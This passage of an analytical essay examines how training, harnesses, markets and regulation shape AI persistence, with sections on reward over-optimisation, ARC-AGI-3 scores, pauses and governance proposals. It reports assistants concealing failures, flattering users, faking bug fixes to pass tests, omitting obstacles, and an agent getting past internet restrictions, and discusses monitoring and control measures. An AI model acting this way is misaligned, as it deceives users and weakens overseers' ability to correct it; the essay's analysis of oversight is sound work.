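A company can choose a more cautious assistant, but it may grow more slowly as a result. The share equation gives a rough idea of how long it can do this before losing much of its market share. Suppose two firms start with equal revenue, and caution makes one grow more slowly by d a month. Its share falls from a half to a quarter after ln(3)/d months. This takes about four and a half years if caution reduces monthly growth by two percentage points, and six months if it reduces it by 18 points, which was Anthropic's average advantage over OpenAI in the first seven months of 2026.

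In this calculation, changes in market share depend only on the difference in growth rates, so if both firms accept the same slowdown, neither loses share to the other. This is why Anthropic could reject a unilateral pause without opposing a general one, and why a company's freedom to be careful depends partly on whether its rivals are careful too.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that firms have some freedom even under strong competition. But GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks later, so the decision may not have hurt the company much. Anthropic, by contrast, had withdrawn a promise that could have kept it out of the race indefinitely. Two cases are a small sample, but they suggest that a company can accept a short delay more easily than an open-ended pause.

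Sometimes docility is no competitive disadvantage, because customers want it. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, and that models have scored better on alignment tests over time. A business that gives an assistant access to its accounts has good reason to prefer one that follows instructions. But "docility" covers several traits that customers reward differently. They quickly notice when an assistant ignores an instruction, but they take longer to notice when it hides a failure and may never notice when it flatters them. An update to GPT-4o made it flatter users, a form of docility that many of them liked.

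Even a company that is free to accept slower growth needs tests that can distinguish an assistant that reports its failures from one that conceals them. Without such tests, its managers can prefer the honest assistant and still choose the other by mistake.

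## Which level contributes most to goal-achieving behaviour

All four levels contribute to a coding assistant's habit of working on after a failed test, so "contributes most" needs a more exact meaning. It could refer to which process turns a system that gives up into one that doesn't, which accounts for the improvement measured between two dates, or which would have to change for developers to end up with a different kind of system. The best answer to the first question seems to be training, and the best answer to the second seems to be changes of recipe. The third question is still open.

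### How hard each level searches

Selection makes some outcomes more probable, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed. It is the natural logarithm of each outcome's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the new distribution, and its unit is the nat. If an outcome that used to happen once in 100 tries becomes certain, the divergence is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats.

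Picking the best of n candidates supplies only a few nats. Let u be the fraction of the population that a candidate beats, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n then has the density nuⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1 as n grows. The winner's average value of ln u is −1/n, so the average logarithm of the density is

ln n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This figure is 0.8 nats for a product team choosing among five releases, 3.6 for researchers choosing among 100 recipes, and 5.9 for researchers choosing among 1,000. Ties between candidates can only lower it.

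Training can go much further because it repeats the selection at every update and acts on every step of a task. In the earlier example of a task with 20 independent steps, training raised the success rate of each step from 50% to 90%. That takes 0.37 nats per step, or 7.4 for the whole task, and matching it would mean picking the best of about 4,300 candidates. For a task with 200 such steps, the total is 74 nats, and matching it would require more than 10³² candidates.

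The figures for different levels aren't directly comparable, because the candidates at one level are attempts and at another are whole recipes. A choice between two equally likely recipes counts for only ln(2), or 0.7 nats, yet it may determine whether a run rewards real bug fixes or anything that passes the tests. Either way, the run then moves the assistant's behaviour by dozens of nats. Counting nats therefore identifies the process that changes behaviour most, but the most important decision may have been made at another level.

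More search also doesn't always give people more of what they want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and then declined. During this decline, called over-optimisation, the score used in training keeps rising while true quality falls.

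The rising part is what one would expect from a bell curve, since shifting one by m standard deviations takes m²/2 nats. Four times the nats therefore buy only twice the gain. For the whole curve, later work uses the formula

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where R is the gain in true quality, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks where ln d = α/β − 1 and is back to zero where ln d = α/β. The second distance is e times the first, so the KL divergence there is e², or about 7.4, times as large. If the coding assistant's honest fixes improved up to 50 nats of training, then by about 370 nats they would be no better than at the start.

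*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preferred answers without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's comparisons as the measure of true quality. The formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

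In these experiments a model graded answers for quality, and a program that runs tests might be easier or harder to exploit. The results still suggest that strong search is useful only while the score remains a good guide. Training contributes most to goal-achieving behaviour, and for the same reason it can do the most to exaggerate a flaw in the criterion.

### One model in two harnesses

Training alone does not easily explain a result from September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal, and change plans when a move fails, so the games are a fair test of goal-achieving behaviour. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of scores for the same model, published on the same day.

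In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can reuse earlier work. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
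| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores in the Provider Adapter and the Standard harness are 37 points apart, although the model's weights are the same in both. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The better result was also cheaper, at $18,817 against $26,098.

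A user with the Standard harness would have seen an assistant that failed far more often, even if the adapter taught Astra nothing and only stopped it from forgetting. That possibility matters for judging Astra's capability.

A better harness isn't enough on its own either. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the effect of retaining Sol's reasoning and enabling compaction. If tripling applied to the 7.8%, Sol would reach about 23%. Going from Sol in the Standard harness to Astra in the Provider Adapter adds 92 points. Changing the model first adds 55 points, and changing the harness then adds 37. In the opposite order, the harness would add about 16 and the model 76. The new model therefore accounts for between 60% and 83% of the rise, and no single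 figure is right because each change increases the gain from the other.

This calculation is rough because OpenAI's and ARC Prize's tests may have differed in other ways. It also assumes that the harness is something people add to the weights, which is becoming less true. In a third harness, which let it run its own code, Astra wrote planners, search programs and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize counts those results as the combined performance of model and tools.

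ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and definite endings, so a harness may matter more or less on an open-ended project. Even so, the result shows that one cannot infer a system's persistence from its training alone.

### What accounts for the measured improvement

The research organisation Epoch AI calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index by combining at least four benchmark scores per model from a pool of over three dozen benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 167 and Anthropic's scored 165. The highest score to date had been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year.

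These figures put a limit on how much selection between the two firms can have contributed. If every customer switched from the weaker model to the stronger one, the average customer's model would improve by 2 points, which is about seven weeks of progress at the frontier. This could happen only once, because nobody would be left to switch. The limit holds under either method of dividing the change among levels, since selection between firms can't contribute more than the difference between the firms allows.

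Customers' actual switching between firms may have lowered the average score of the models they used. Anthropic's share of the two firms' combined revenue run rate rose from 31% to 62% in the first seven months of 2026. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, at 155.1 and Anthropic's best, Claude Opus 4.5, at 150.0. If that gap had lasted and revenue tracked usage, the shift would have lowered the average by 0.31 × 5.1, or 1.6 points, while the frontier rose by about 8 points. Anthropic had caught up by June, so the real figure is smaller, but customers were clearly not choosing firms by their position on this index.

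The likely reason is that they were buying something else, such as a good coding agent. A capability index is an imperfect measure of goal-achieving behaviour, because a model can score higher by answering science questions better without becoming more persistent. The scores are also uncertain. GPT-5.5 Pro's 90% interval is 159.0 to 164.9, so a 2-point difference may not be real.

Including more developers raises the limit somewhat. In Epoch's data from 1 September, the latest models from xAI and Meta were six or seven points below the leader, so moving all their users to the leader would add about half a year's progress. The range of scores within one firm is much larger. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 161.7 and 143.6, within two weeks of each other. A customer who moved from Instant to Pro would gain 18 points, more than the frontier gains in a year. Decisions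 about prices and default models can therefore change what people use far more than competition between the leading firms does.

None of this explains why the most capable models improved. Epoch AI tested four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, seem to have driven it. The acceleration also roughly coincides with the leading firms' greater use of reinforcement learning. This evidence points to training recipes as the source of the acceleration.

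Epoch's trend lines allow a rough estimate of this effect. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the line for older models stood at about 132.6 and was rising by 6 points a year. Had that trend continued, it would have reached about 143.7 by June 2026, when the line for reasoning models was at 162.0. The old trend would therefore account for 11 of the 29 points gained, and the change of recipe for the other 18, or about 60%. This probably overstates the recipe's contribution, because firms were also spending more on computing power and would have found other uses for it without the new recipe.

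The change also spread by copying, since Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic all had reasoning models within six months of OpenAI's. It therefore belongs mostly to the transmission term for firms in the Price equation.

Some of the latest progress has not reached the market. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as observing that the recent acceleration at Anthropic is visible only when you include its unreleased internal models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) Customers had not chosen among those models, though their payments may have helped fund them.

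### Time horizons

METR's time horizons come closer to measuring goal-achieving behaviour, because an agent has to carry out a whole software task. METR records how long human experts need for each task. It then fits a logistic curve to an agent's successes and failures, as described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% success. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

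The estimates become very uncertain for the most capable models. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the task set gave little evidence of its limit, and the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR called any estimate above 16 hours unreliable on that task set. Estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) changed its task set and testing software in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, though the models had not changed.

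Equal multiples of time horizon also need not be equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the increase from GPT-4 to o1 falls within the easier range, so it is weaker evidence for the new training recipe than a tenfold increase suggests.

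METR's tasks also differ from real work. According to METR's own list, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real research work are far shorter. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

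METR's time horizons can't separate the levels' contributions, because METR tests a model and its harness together. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus thinks much of the recent gain came from code interpreters, verification and harnesses, not from larger models. The ARC-AGI-3 scores make this plausible but don't show how much of METR's trend came from these additions. One could find out by running GPT-5 in the newest harness and the newest model in GPT-5's harness.

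### What would happen if demand changed

To find out what sets the direction of development, which the share equation and the capability index can't show, we have to ask what would differ if market demand changed while the algorithms stayed the same. Suppose businesses stopped paying for overnight coding and started paying for short, careful advice. If markets set the direction, the coding assistant's successors should ask more questions and leave more of the work to their users within a year or so. If researchers' own aims set it, training would continue much as before and the firms would lose money. If long tasks favour goal pursuit under almost any criterion, assistants would still become more persistent, as long as the advice required long research.

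There is good evidence that markets affect which tasks developers train models to do. OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to produce slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow professional conventions in law, sales, finance and accounting. Scientific curiosity is unlikely to explain that choice. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that customers really want to know the price per task. A developer that competes on that price has a reason to train models to finish tasks and to use few tokens doing so. But this evidence is about recent products, and it doesn't show that customers caused the initial turn towards long tasks.

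The timing suggests that researchers contributed more than the market. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, more than a year before Claude Code's run rate reached $1 billion. OpenAI explained that Sol's low ARC-AGI-3 scores were puzzling because Sol could solve the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in mathematics, and finish the game Pokémon FireRed. Few customers pay for either. But managers may have approved the research because they expected to sell agents later, and a famous proof also impresses investors.

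The third explanation does not depend on any particular customer or researcher. Suppose each step of a task goes wrong 10% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. One assistant never corrects its errors, while another corrects 80% of them, so only 2% of its steps leave an uncorrected error.

| Steps in the task | Finished without repairs | Finished with repairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
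| 1 | 90% | 98% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 59% | 90% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 12% | 67% | 5.5 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% | 71 |

The habit of noticing and repairing errors hardly matters on single-step tasks, but on 50-step tasks an assistant with this habit succeeds 71 times as often as one without it. The calculation is the same for a tax return, a proof or a break-in, so selection based only on the final result will favour the habit, and more strongly as tasks get longer.

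"Almost any criterion" has exceptions. A score that penalises effort can select against persistence, as the payment rule for tokens did in the arithmetic market, and so would a reward for asking permission. The explanation also assumes long tasks scored at the end, which somebody had to choose. It better explains why assistants trained for very different purposes might all become persistent than why firms trained them on such tasks.

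### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Demand for an ability also has limited effect if training can't produce it. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models' performance on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the new tests include tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and gains have been larger there.

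AI firms would presumably pay well for a model that could design good evaluations, so demand alone doesn't produce a skill. Hardly anyone pays for skill at puzzle games, but a program can score them, and progress has been very fast. These two cases suggest that ease of checking matters more than demand. Professional documents are a partial counterexample, because their quality is hard to check automatically, yet OpenAI reports improvement. A fair test would compare many skills that are equally easy to check but differ in how much customers pay for them. If models improved faster at the skills customers pay more for, the case for markets would be much stronger.

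Company records could settle the question of timing if they showed when a firm began building each training environment, how much it spent, and what reasons people gave. If environments for long coding tasks usually followed customers' requests by a few months, demand probably prompted them. If the environments came first, one would still have to check whether sales forecasts were among the reasons. Sudden changes in demand would be more informative than forecasts. If a large group of customers left for reasons unrelated to the product, such as a new law, outsiders could see whether the firm's next models changed direction.

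OpenAI began with consumers and Anthropic with businesses, so if customers determine how models develop, the two firms' models should have different strengths. Their nearly equal positions on Epoch's index don't test this, because two models can reach the same total with different skills. Even a close match on every skill would not rule out customers' influence, because the firms copy each other and increasingly compete for the same customers.

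The claim about long tasks is the easiest to test. Researchers could train five copies of one model with the same algorithm and computing budget but different criteria. One copy could train on long coding tasks, another on long proofs, and a third on long games, each scored only at the end. A fourth could practise short questions, and a fifth could do the long coding tasks with a penalty for every token. Each copy would then face the same unfamiliar long task with obstacles, in the same harness. If the first three persisted and the last two didn't, the length of the tasks and the way of scoring them would matter more than their subject. If only the copy trained on coding persisted, and only when the new task involved code, whoever chose the subject would have influenced the result more than this explanation allows.

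## Which levels can be governed

A rule can change selection by restricting which variants may exist, changing the criterion they have to meet, or limiting what the next round inherits. For the coding assistant, a government could ban versions that nobody can switch off, require a test for honest reporting before launch, or forbid training a new model from the weights of one that faked its fixes. Rana and Singh list similar options for AI that can evolve: controlling replication, controlling heredity and reshaping selection.

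Many current proposals come from the companies themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a US law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a limit on the pace of the frontier as a whole. In the table, "proposed" marks measures that had no legal force in early December.

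| Level | Which variants may exist | Criterion | What the next round inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours in a training run | Training without internet access (OpenAI's practice) | Graders that penalise exploits (OpenAI's guidelines) | No outside rule, though a company can discard a run's weights |
| Training recipes | A block on training if safeguards lag behind capabilities (proposed by Amodei) | Safety cases and company thresholds (company practice) | A wait before a new model helps build its successors (14 days at Anthropic, 60–90 days proposed by Amodei) |
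| Releases | Orders to withdraw a model (EU law) | Tests by agencies or licensed testers (proposed by Amodei) | Lineage records for prompts, memories and weights (proposed by Rana and Singh) |
| Firms | Merger control (existing law), but no licence to develop AI | Liability and purchasing conditions (existing law) | Protection of weights and limits on distillation (proposed by Amodei) |

The law is strongest for releases and firms, although training and recipes seem to do most to shape behaviour.

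### Training runs

Nobody can approve each update in a run, but people can decide whether the run starts, what it rewards and when it stops.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a full safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, but OpenAI admits that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aircraft or nuclear power.

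The team responsible for a run has to cover its training, containment and monitoring. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague from outside the team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

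A run is easier to stop if any one reviewer can veto it than if a majority must agree. If three reviewers each had a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and judged independently, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. But the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same employer, so the real figure is probably lower.

By 18 November, OpenAI had put part of this into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases, requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the computing power needed for monitoring in August at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, so a fixed computing budget would support only about 83% as much model use as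 it would without monitoring.

Outsiders can verify little of this without the company's permission. Under the guidelines, auditors should have enough access to check a safety case, and serious incidents should be followed by public reports, but only OpenAI can enforce these provisions.

The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. A team could avoid them by letting the assistant try to fix thousands of bugs, keeping the attempts that pass the tests and fine-tuning the model on those. This also selects behaviour by its outcome and can reward the same faked fixes. A rule would be harder to avoid if it covered any training on a model's own scored attempts.

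### Training recipes

Recipes are easier to govern than single updates. A few people approve each large run, which takes weeks or months and leaves records.

Company thresholds are the oldest control at this level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies that set conditions for halting development when a company's safeguards can't manage the risks. But the company decides whether it has met the conditions. After OpenAI's models hacked another company in July 2026, experts thought the models might have reached a risk category in which OpenAI's policy required a pause (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). A company can also rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

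Evaluators embedded in a company, with access like an employee's, could check such decisions. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

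OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised employee-like access too, but the agreements his company signed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they are short pilots without access to the company's Slack messages, and none examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the research teams' members and chooses which staff they can interview.

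Still, some of the terms described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) are useful. The six evaluators on the four-month project may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told them, they can report the refusal. Readers can then tell whether the evaluators found no problem or the company blocked the question.

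Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding evaluators and no standard for what they should see. An evaluator that needs the company to renew its contract has a reason to be lenient, as does a team that wants its own training recipe to be chosen.

Evaluators make a recipe's criterion easier to check, while a waiting period slows inheritance by delaying when a new model can help build the next one. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait. The table shows how many generations a company could complete in a year if each needed its predecessor's help from the start.

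| Days to build one generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 52 | 17 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait matters most when development is fastest, because it allows only about four generations a year even if building one takes almost no time. The 14-day wait would allow 26. A company could weaken either limit by giving the old model a better harness during the wait, or by splitting a big improvement into steps too small to count as significant.

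Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared capability thresholds instead. A developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before its model crosses one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI favours basing these thresholds on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Outsiders can't verify the company's perplexity figures, and its chief scientist accepts that they are hard to compare between laboratories. A threshold based mainly on perplexity would also push developers towards improvements that perplexity doesn't measure, such as longer chain-of-thought reasoning.

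### Releases

A release is public, so regulators can see when it happens, test the product and order changes. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, the maximum fine is about 11 days of sales, so withdrawal is probably the bigger threat.

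State measures on frontier AI include California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI takes in $3 million in about 40 minutes, so the law's main effect is likely to come from the information it makes public.

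Amodei's plan would go further by having government agencies or licensed testers examine models and letting the authorities block a release. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). An earlier draft bill from Anthropic leaked in October and angered safety advocates, who thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company agreed to revise it.

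Companies can avoid release rules by keeping a model for internal use, where it can still help train its successors. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models regulated by California's act and the EU's. It also applies to some internal uses, where it addresses the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Amodei would require a risk assessment before any internal training or deployment of a new frontier model.

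A model whose release is blocked can still contribute to later models. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hopes to run more reinforcement learning on the base model behind the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and turn the results into future GPT-6 models. A regulator that wants to stop a fault from spreading therefore needs to know what a company does with a rejected model.

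### Markets

Nobody decides which AI firms grow, but governments can change what makes growth profitable. Liability does this by making developers pay for harm. In the earlier example, a bold assistant saves users $6 more per task than a cautious one but causes an average of $10 in damage. If the developer could charge for the savings but had to pay for all the damage, it would lose money on the bold version. If customers could trace and prove less than 60% of the damage, it would profit. Liability therefore works much better with reliable records of what the assistant did. Without them, a company gains by leaving few traces.

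ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court may take years to decide, and by then the company will have replaced the models involved many times. Amodei's plan would leave companies liable even if they passed a test and complied with the new safety rules.

Governments can also set criteria as customers. A 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required US agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Agencies could likewise require coding assistants to report failed tests, but a developer could meet the condition in a government version and sell the old one to everyone else.

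Competition law can limit cooperation on safety. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and an agreement to delay new models could be seen as doing that. A law that imposed the same delay on every firm would avoid the problem. A standards body faces less legal risk if it publishes tests and leaves release dates to its members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

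Leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary, in September. They pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors. But it may also have let OpenAI present a narrower programme as fulfilling its pledge. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

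A law that slowed all firms equally would leave their market shares unchanged, but it couldn't bind competitors abroad. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate that US laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers progressed at full speed, two 90-day waits or three 60-day waits would use up a six-month lead. Amodei therefore also wants tighter export controls. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) names three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment that he asked Congress to pass.

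Critics attack the plan from both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei doesn't say how to hold regulators accountable, and that established firms would end up writing the rules. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down isn't enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

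### The pauses of 2026

Companies also stopped some of their own training in 2026, which is a rough test of how much they can restrain themselves without a law.

| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
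| Anthropic, summer | Some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, autumn | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | At most about eight weeks, from late September |
| Anthropic, autumn | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed security failures. The summer pause came after the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The autumn pause came after an agent got past internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Amodei said no incident had caused Anthropic's autumn delay, which the company would extend if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

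For much of this time, the two companies did not slow down together. In August, as OpenAI slowed down, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's summer pause was narrower than OpenAI's, and it completed training runs between July and October. When OpenAI shelved Astra, thezvi urged Anthropic to respond by withholding new top models until the end of the year. Anthropic announced its delay two months later. Freedom Bunker, a secondhand source, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

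Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". On Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress is close to the gap between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's in September. So Anthropic could lose its place near the front for a while, but not its business. OpenAI's revenue grew as fast as Anthropic's in the third quarter despite the summer pause, although a delay in training would probably affect sales later.

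OpenAI says its autumn pause set it back competitively, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. That uncertainty could discourage longer pauses more than the loss of a few weeks does. Evaluators embedded at every leading company could reduce the uncertainty if they were allowed to report what each company was training. So far, companies have been willing to pause for weeks, on dates and terms they set themselves, but none has had to choose between a pause of many months and its position in the market.

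### Proposals from evolutionary theory

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call for central control over AI replication, so that systems can't spread copies of themselves without permission. Most of this control already exists for closed models, because the developer or its cloud partner runs the servers that hold the weights. Replication of open-weight models would be very difficult to control, since anyone can copy the files. A government would have to control the data centres that run the models.

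Control over weights would also miss some evolution. In the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, all the agents shared the same weights and only the prompts were copied and selected. Rana and Singh therefore propose looking at the whole system around the model. Their assessment covers five properties:

- whether it can create new instances of itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next
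- whether it can vary them, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning
- whether rewards, usage or the ability to evade controls decide which variants survive
- whether it can reach browsers, cloud resources or other outside systems

In Continual Harness, an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. A coding assistant whose copies share a memory would also have several of these properties.

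Rana and Singh want developers to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools, reward models and merged weights. Such records could show whether GPT-6.2's tendency to omit obstacles was inherited from an earlier model. Rana and Singh also propose limits on release, such as barring agents from buying cloud computing independently or deploying themselves without supervision, and requiring agent variants to carry a signature and be revocable.

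These limits are clear, but most are yes-or-no rules, and the proposal gives no measured threshold for the five properties together. Epidemiology suggests one for replication, based on R, the average number of unauthorised copies that each instance starts. If R is 0.5, an outbreak that starts with 100 instances will total about 200 before it dies out. If R is above 1, the population will tend to grow until something stops it. Measuring R safely would require a sealed test environment, and the result might not hold outside it.

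Harré looks instead at how groups manage shared resources. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found eight principles behind lasting institutions for doing this, including clear boundaries, a say for those affected, monitoring, and sanctions that start small and grow. Harré shows how such sanctions work in the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players gets one year in jail if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other gets three years. Defecting saves a player one year, whatever the other does.

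Harré adds a penalty of λk years, where k is the number of times the player has defected and λ sets the severity. If λ is 0.4, the penalty reaches 1.2 years at k = 3, and the player no longer gains by defecting. Two competing developers face a similar choice when each would gain by continuing to train while the other paused. An institution could tolerate a first broken promise and still remove the gain from breaking promises repeatedly.

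The sanctions work only if someone can count the defections, which again requires access to the companies. In Harré's model, rules spread among organisations according to their benefit minus the cost of monitoring, enforcement and coordination. OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead is one example, and if only careful firms bear it, competition may remove the rule along with its benefits.

A standards body run by three large developers would satisfy some of Ostrom's principles, since the members could monitor one another and adapt the rules. It would do less well on the principle that those affected should have a say, because customers, smaller firms and the public would bear many of the harms without having written the rules.

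### Do controls select for systems that evade them?

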